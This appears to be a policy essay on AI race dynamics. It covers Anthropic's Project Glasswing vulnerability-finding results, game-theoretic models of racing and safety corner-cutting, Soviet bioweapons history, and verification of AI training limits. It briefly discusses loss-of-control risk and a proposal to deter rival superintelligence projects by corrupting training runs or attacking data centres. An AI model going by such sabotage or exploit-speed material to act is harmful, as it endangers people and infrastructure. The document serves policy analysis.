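On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers used them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use in *Claude Project Glasswing*, which lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

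Anthropic's reason was a version of premise 1. In its launch announcement, the company warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*). In June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

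Anthropic attributes Mythos's skill at hacking to the model's general strength in coding, and did not build it as a defence. Glasswing therefore helps to justify how the company released Mythos, but not the decision to train it. Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have built the model can still be glad that defenders got it first.

It is also unclear how much the defenders needed Mythos in particular. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The comparison is suggestive but wasn't controlled. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic itself says that customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three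 weeks.

The head start was probably a few months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos. Models that anyone can download took longer. AISI had found them 4 to 5 months behind on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, but cautioned that this gap did not show how soon they would match Mythos. Kimi K3's poor score on cyberattack skills suggests that downloadable models had not matched Mythos by July.

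Anthropic also released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, two months after starting Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that it runs on the same underlying model but passes risky requests to a weaker one. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for such a release. After the release, the defenders kept an advantage only to the extent that the new safeguards worked.

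Anthropic also did not keep the restricted model entirely to its chosen partners. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group that gained access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos because outsiders might misuse it.

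### How many flaws have been fixed

In November the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

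Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figure is higher because the dashboard counts every patch that maintainers have released, including those from maintainers who never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's number is the better guide to how much software maintainers have repaired. Openwall (2026) preserves the equivalent figures from May, so readers can see the trend.

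| Open-source flaws, by Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. People have to check each finding, write a report and design a repair, and they can't do this as fast as a model can find flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October and manually reviewed about 6,000.

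Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, of which 34 were public by early November. He had found that 19 of those 34 were not security flaws and six were minor security flaws, and he had not yet assessed the other nine.

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment, but it had already answered much of the criticism. In May it said that many patches were still on the way and that it was probably missing some, but conceded that Mythos was adding to the load on an overstretched system. In October it began letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, which speeds up reporting but leaves them with more of the checking.

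Cornelißen points out that the published figures leave out what the partners repair in their own products. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic's total doesn't show how many they had fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful defence would also produce a low number, so we can't tell from this figure whether Glasswing was needed.

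### When the defence gains more than the attack

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic says a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on one such flaw in Windows. If users take a month to install a patch, attackers working at that speed have almost the whole month to exploit the flaw. Finding flaws faster then helps defenders only if users also install patches faster.

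The benefit therefore depends on how quickly the software is updated. A browser that updates itself can be safe within days, while a hospital device may run old code for years. The same discovery could make the browser's users safer and leave the hospital more exposed.

Defenders gain most when many people rely on the same code. Mythos found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. The maintainers had to write only one fix, which device makers could then copy with almost no extra work. The fix also protects users in rival countries, so other governments have less reason to see it as preparation for an attack than they would a secret collection of flaws. Each fix also lasts, since a stronger model can't later exploit a flaw that has been removed.

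Biological defences spread much more slowly than software fixes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that AI may soon pose biological risks like the ones Mythos posed for software, and notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators. Emergency vaccines can be much quicker, as they were for Covid-19, but manufacturers still have to make and deliver a dose for each person, and an attacker can alter the pathogen to evade the vaccine. A few months' head start was enough for Mozilla to repair a browser used around the world, but with a model that could design new pathogens, the same head start would probably run out before most people had been vaccinated.

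## When building first is the best reply, and how much risk it adds

When both sides use the argument, each is the "someone else" that the other has in mind. Each side then decides according to what it expects the other to do, which the earlier calculation for a single builder left out by treating the rival's behaviour as a probability. Both sides may also give up some safety to stay ahead. This makes premise 4 harder to judge, because the harm our programme adds should include the extra risks the rival takes in response.

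### Three games

A payoff table shows what each side gets from every combination of choices. A choice is the best reply to a rival's move if no other choice gives a higher payoff against that move. It is dominant if it is the best reply whatever the rival does. The table below gives our payoffs in three games where each side either builds or holds back. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

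| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Only we build | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the rival builds | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Best reply if the rival holds back** | Build | Hold back | Build |
| **Best reply if the rival builds** | Build | Build | Hold back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, building is dominant. Promises of restraint don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

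The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and a hunter who suspects the others will leave goes after a hare instead. Similarly, two governments that both prefer restraint can end up building if neither trusts the other.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so the best reply to a driver who will not swerve is to swerve. If the race to superintelligence is like this, then "they will build it anyway" is a reason to hold back. Chicken also rewards bluffing. A government may get the technology to itself by convincing its rival that it will build regardless, so its claims that it can't be stopped are poor evidence of what it would do. If both governments commit themselves to building, both build, which in this game is the worst outcome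 for each.

### How the payoffs change the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and then change one payoff at a time. In their model, each state chooses whether to race, so a state that chooses not to can still develop AI at a careful pace.

| Version | Neither races | We race alone | We hold back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Racing is dominant |
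| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Racing is still dominant |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing is never worse, and better if the rival races |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. These include the war, misuse and loss of control that *The Manhattan Trap* warns of, as well as a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before better ones replace them. And tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if nobody is prepared to stop development.

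Despite these dangers, each state still does better by racing as long as a mutual race scores 1 and holding back alone scores 0. Many warnings about an AI race show only that both countries would be worse off if both raced, which is already true in a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They say that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. Racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state that sees any chance that its rival will race would still race.

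Only raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 gives a state a positive reason to hold back. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking. But their case against racing depends on cooperation being possible and valuable, as well as on racing being dangerous.

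Racing is the best reply to a racing rival in all four versions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because they think racing provokes rivals. Their doubt is a fair objection to premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't resolve the hardest case for premise 4.

They do mention that the tables might be too favourable to racing, because the payoffs leave out that human extinction could be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a mutual race scored below 0, the payoff for holding back alone, then holding back would become the best reply to a racing rival. With the starting payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint and 4 for racing alone, the game would then be chicken. However, a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so the payoff for holding back alone would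 have to fall too. The best reply to a racing rival therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

### How competition reduces safety

A developer can cut a few corners or many, which a table with two choices can't represent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. The model uses these quantities:

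- n is the number of teams.
- s is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). If the team wins, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- x is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

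The team with the highest x − s wins, so each team can improve its chances by being less safe. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when

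s = μ/(2e),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e). If μ is 2e or more, both teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
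|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because each team gains more by beating its rivals. Adding teams usually raises it too, because each team is then less likely to win. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, so a team with a one in five chance of winning has less reason to be careful than one with an even chance.

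The effect of knowing teams' capabilities is less obvious. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only if they are weak, and a weak team rarely wins. If teams know everyone's capability, even a strong team takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. Teams that don't know even their own capability can't tell whether they are weak or in a close race, so they never have a special reason to take big risks.

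There are exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as in the table's second row. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

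In this model, a team with no competitors would take full precautions, so all of the risk comes from competition. Someone who enters the race to be the careful builder therefore makes the existing builder less careful. The earlier calculation counted the harm from our own programme as c, but it had no separate term for this effect, which would raise d, the harm when both sides have the technology. The model probably exaggerates the effect, since it assumes that enough care eliminates all danger. A lone developer could still make a mistake or hurry for profit.

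The finding about knowledge also depends on the teams choosing their safety levels only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels the firms can sustain either a race or a slower pace, and at high levels they can sustain only the slower pace.

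In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from abandoning a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot respond to one another after choosing, so they have no use for monitoring each other's progress. Real developers watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether openness would help two rivals slow down.

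### Racing when a disaster would hit both sides

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that two rivals may not hold back, however large the possible disaster, if it would hurt both equally. Suppose that AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and that deploying it costs 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe, and otherwise each side loses 500.

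The side that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −70. If it waits and the rival deploys instead, it can expect −0.2 × 500 = −100. Deploying is better by 30, although both sides would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 1,000 changes the two figures to −170 and −200, but the difference is still 30 because the side faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether it or its rival deploys.

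With the original figures, each side rushes to deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens it by raising the upper limit but not the lower one. Tan contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, in which a state that did not strike first could expect to survive. The harm from nuclear war therefore counted only against striking.

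The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if we wait. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability p, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then has an expected value of −100p, which is better than −70 if p is below 0.7. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, waiting would be better for any p below 0.85. So a larger disaster favours waiting when the rival is not certain to deploy. Tan's result strongly supports racing against a rival that nothing can stop, but it gives no reason to think that any particular rival is unstoppable.

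The case for building first also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser still got a quarter of the value, AGI would have to be worth 25 before anyone rushed. As the loser's share approached half, the reason to be first would disappear.

Tan also considers a builder that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, waiting is worth −150 and the advantage of deploying first grows from 30 to 80. The disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a larger one gives the builder more reason to race. People who are especially afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to build it, if they think they are more careful than everyone else.

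A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference between their conclusions to timing, because the RAND model describes states that have not yet decided whether to race, while the rivals Tan describes are already racing. It therefore matters whether China is already racing, and the evidence so far does not suggest that its government is.

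### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states might stop racing out of self-interest. Its seven authors include Dung and two people who work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

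A safe victory scores 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat scores 0. Loss of control scores −C for both states, and C can be larger than 1. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence takes, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does (a stag hunt) |
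| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A state therefore pauses while its rival races only if it thinks losing control would be more than about nine times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival pauses, the state prefers to pause too when that ratio is above 1.6. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the first threshold to about 2.2 and the second to about 0.8, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

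Suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88 per cent of the time if neither cut corners. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does better to pause whatever the other state does, and the other does better to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. An American government that slowed down because it had a comfortable lead could therefore tempt China to race, if Chinese leaders feared losing control less than losing the contest.

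The results depend on how bad governments think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as worse, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that the governments that would have to pause share it. The Trump administration has since sought global dominance in AI, and Roussel and colleagues offer little evidence about Chinese leaders.

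The model also overstates the benefits of pausing, because a state that pauses can still win and then runs no risk. It therefore describes very careful development better than a ban. The game is played only once, between two states, and ends when one of them succeeds. In reality, the loser could keep going and build a dangerous system later.

A disaster hurts everyone in both Tan's model and the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, but they reach opposite conclusions because they differ on whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, so holding back doesn't reduce the risk. In the moratorium model, holding back reduces the risk because the careful state sometimes wins and its rival may pause as well.

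### How much risk hurrying could add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much danger racing might add. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. A company that reaches that second level sooner has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three.

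| | Companies race | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so these figures are not forecasts. The large benefit of slowing down comes mainly from the assumption that each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If researchers learned much less in a year, slowing down would help much less. If they learned nothing, it could increase the danger by leaving people exposed to risky systems for longer.

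Gan finds two reasons why the companies go too fast. Each wants to beat the others, and each bears only part of the harm that its speed could cause. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between 75 and 4.1 per cent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the companies are first made to bear all the harm they cause, and its average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. By that average, the wish to win accounts for most of the extra danger in this example, though its share depends on the method of counting.

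Doing more safety research without slowing down helps only moderately. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. One company slowing down alone also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially.

These results partly support a careful company's claim that stopping alone would achieve little, but they do not support racing. In the earlier calculation, our own programme added a harm of 20, and building was the better choice if the rival had a 90 per cent chance of building. If hurrying raised that harm to 35, the expected loss would be 92 from building and 90 from abstaining. Premise 4 can therefore be true of a programme that works at a safe pace but stop being true if that programme starts to race.

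### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this assumption by letting players copy whatever strategies are doing well. In a short race for a large prize, where ignoring safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off if all ignore safety when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, and if all play safe when it is above. But safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent, so between these levels players end up in a race that leaves them all worse off.

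Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more money each round, whatever the other player did.

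A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. For a winner that had always played unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A winner that had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

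Participants chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent version and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. A participant's odds of playing unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so.

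The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Fernández Domingos and Han's regression, when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 57 per cent. But the effect is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate cases by the players' previous moves, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

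The rules also rewarded playing unsafe just once, so some unsafe choices were good bets rather than signs of panic. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, a participant who played unsafe once against a rival who never did would win with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That participant could expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

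These results are weak evidence about how states or AI companies would behave. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, while a government has advisers, laws and years to negotiate. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main fear about superintelligence is that one developer's mistake would harm everyone. Behaviour may also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same game. Every participant in the original experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved without one.

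## Choices other than building or standing aside

The participants in that experiment had only two options, safe or unsafe development. The "someone else will build it" argument usually offers two as well: build the technology, or stand aside and leave the rival alone with it. Anyone who fears the rival enough will then choose to build. Premise 5 says that nothing else would do better, but a government has at least five other courses:

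- It can agree with the rival that neither will build, and check that both keep their word.
- It can hold back for as long as the rival does, without a treaty.
- It can deny the rival the materials.
- It can deter the rival by threatening to punish or sabotage its work.
- It can stay able to build quickly without building.

A government can combine these choices, and it can pursue some of them while building the technology itself. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that made Germany's heavy water while the Manhattan Project continued in America.

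### We stop if you stop

Conditional restraint means holding back as long as the rival does too, and it is the natural policy in a stag hunt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried it in November 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. The Soviets resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The Americans exploded a bomb underground two weeks later, but they were not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states held back. Less than two months later the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones.

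Conditional restraint worked tolerably well for testing because a large nuclear explosion is hard to hide. The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the rival breaks the arrangement with probability p, and we notice in time with probability v. If we notice, we build too, and the harm is 20 + 60 = 80. If we don't, the rival has the technology alone, and the harm is 100. The expected loss is

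p[80v + 100(1 − v)].

| Chance the rival cheats (p) | Chance we notice in time (v) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 75.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 25.2 |

Building from the start has an expected loss of 77. If the rival is almost sure to cheat (the top of the table), even good detection makes restraint only slightly better than building. Detection helps far more if it deters the rival from cheating (the bottom of the table).

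The table also assumes that we lose nothing by starting late. If a late start added 15 to the harm, the 75.6 would rise to 86.4, and building from the start would be better. Conditional restraint therefore depends on being ready to build.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

The hardest historical case for advocates of restraint began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on the Soviets doing the same. His advisers doubted the weapons were much use, since their effects were slow and unpredictable and the country could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that, through its programme, the United States was showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill as many people as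 nuclear weapons could.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the renunciation into a general ban, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 its leaders ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons based on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Western governments argued about the cause for years. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik,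 the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

### What the Soviets believed

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them converted or derelict.

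American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, the former CIA analyst who studied the nuclear aircraft, wrote in 2000 that around the time of the renunciation the United States had used double agents to feed the Soviets false reports of a secret American germ programme. The reports' influence on Soviet leaders is unknown. But if Garthoff is right, American intelligence was undermining the reassurance that another part of the government was trying to give.

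Other testimony suggests that the Soviets acted more from opportunity than from fear. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled in *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the military was content to sign the convention because, without inspections, nobody would know whether it complied. Soviet scientists had also been telling their leaders that the country was falling behind in molecular biology, and a weapons programme was a way to get money for the field. Officials in different posts could have had different motives, and Alibek's belief may have been sincere even if it was not the reason the programme grew.

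### Did restraint fail?

On one reading, it did. The American example did not persuade the Soviets to stop. They built the weapon anyway, as premise 1 predicts, and a treaty without inspections helped them by making Western governments less suspicious.

On the other reading, the United States lost little, because it didn't need the weapon. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines and detectors might have, and the renunciation still allowed research on them. American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack about as well as anything could. In the calculation, q and r are both 1, because the rival is certain to build whatever we do, but D and d are nearly equal. If D is 100 and d is 95, building gains 5, which is less than the 20 that our own programme adds.

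These readings are compatible, because the first is about premise 1, which was true, and the second is about premise 3, which was close to false. Together they make a strong counterexample to the claim that a rival's cheating always justifies building. They give less reason to think abstaining is safe when the abstainer has no substitute for the technology. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, nuclear weapons would not make up for lacking superintelligence.

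Inspections might also have changed the outcome. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and what they saw, including chambers for testing germs in the air, convinced them that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, which the Soviets denied. A programme of that size would have been much harder to build up under regular visits.

### Denying materials and staying ready

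Export controls on AI chips are the main current attempt to deny a rival the technology. They don't need China's consent, but they need other countries' help, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw few Chinese orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. He attributed this to China building up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls are delaying China, but they are also giving it a stronger reason to make its own chips.

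A state can keep the ability to build a weapon without building one, which nuclear strategists call a latent capability. Japan has reactors, separated plutonium and skilled engineers, and could probably make a bomb fairly quickly, but has chosen not to. For AI, this might mean keeping large data centres and a strong research staff but not doing the most dangerous training runs. The country with more chips is better placed to do this, which is part of Parrack's case that the United States has room to slow down.

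A rival may see readiness to finish the technology as a threat, and the staff and equipment are expensive to keep. Readiness also works only if those holding back can finish the technology before the rival turns its lead into power. Nobody knows how long either would take for superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

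Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. To make it more stable, they propose that governments tell one another which projects they would attack and how they might escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* treats an attack on American data centres as a reason not to race, and the proposal relies on the threat of such an attack to keep everyone from racing. The proposal also directly challenges premise 5, because the United States doesn't need to build superintelligence first if it can stop a Chinese one by sabotage.

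Timing is the weakest point of deterrence by sabotage. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, based on signs that may be ambiguous. An AI company's most ambitious commercial model and a state's bid for domination could use the same buildings and chips. A government that acts early may therefore start a conflict over a commercial product, but if it waits for certainty it may be too late, especially if AI systems speed up research without any new construction.

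Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer can likewise keep copies of a model's weights in many places and resume training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to spread out, hide and fortify their data centres, which would make sabotage and inspection harder.

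It is also unclear whether anyone would believe the threat, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that hacking is less provocative and easier to deny, and that even an uncertain threat makes a huge investment look risky. Such threats could plausibly delay a rival by months, but they are a poor way to keep the peace over many years, because each side would have to keep judging correctly how close the other was.

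### What inspectors could detect

An agreement to limit AI needs a way to detect cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to their plan because the parties don't trust each other.

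Scale is the easier of the two to check. The Soviets could hide their germ programme in ordinary-looking drug factories, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. These use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can help to estimate. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could register each one when it leaves the factory, though they would need China's cooperation for chips made there.

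Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the record. If a forbidden run used 5 per cent of the registered chips, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would fall to 39 per cent if the run used 0.5 per cent of the registered chips, and to zero if its chips had never been registered.

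Small hidden sites are therefore the main difficulty. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3. A secret site with 5,000 would need about 490 days. It might draw less than 10 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, so satellites could easily miss it, but spies and informers would have 16 months to discover it. If better methods cut the computing needed by nine-tenths, the same site could finish in about 49 days, so a limit on scale has to become stricter as methods improve.

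Inspectors would find almost no evidence of some kinds of progress. They could not see a new training idea in a researcher's notebook, and someone who stole a model would leave no training run to detect. Inspectors would also struggle to tell some training from ordinary use, because training by trial and error uses much of its computing power to generate answers, as serving customers does. Enforcing limits on research would mostly have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

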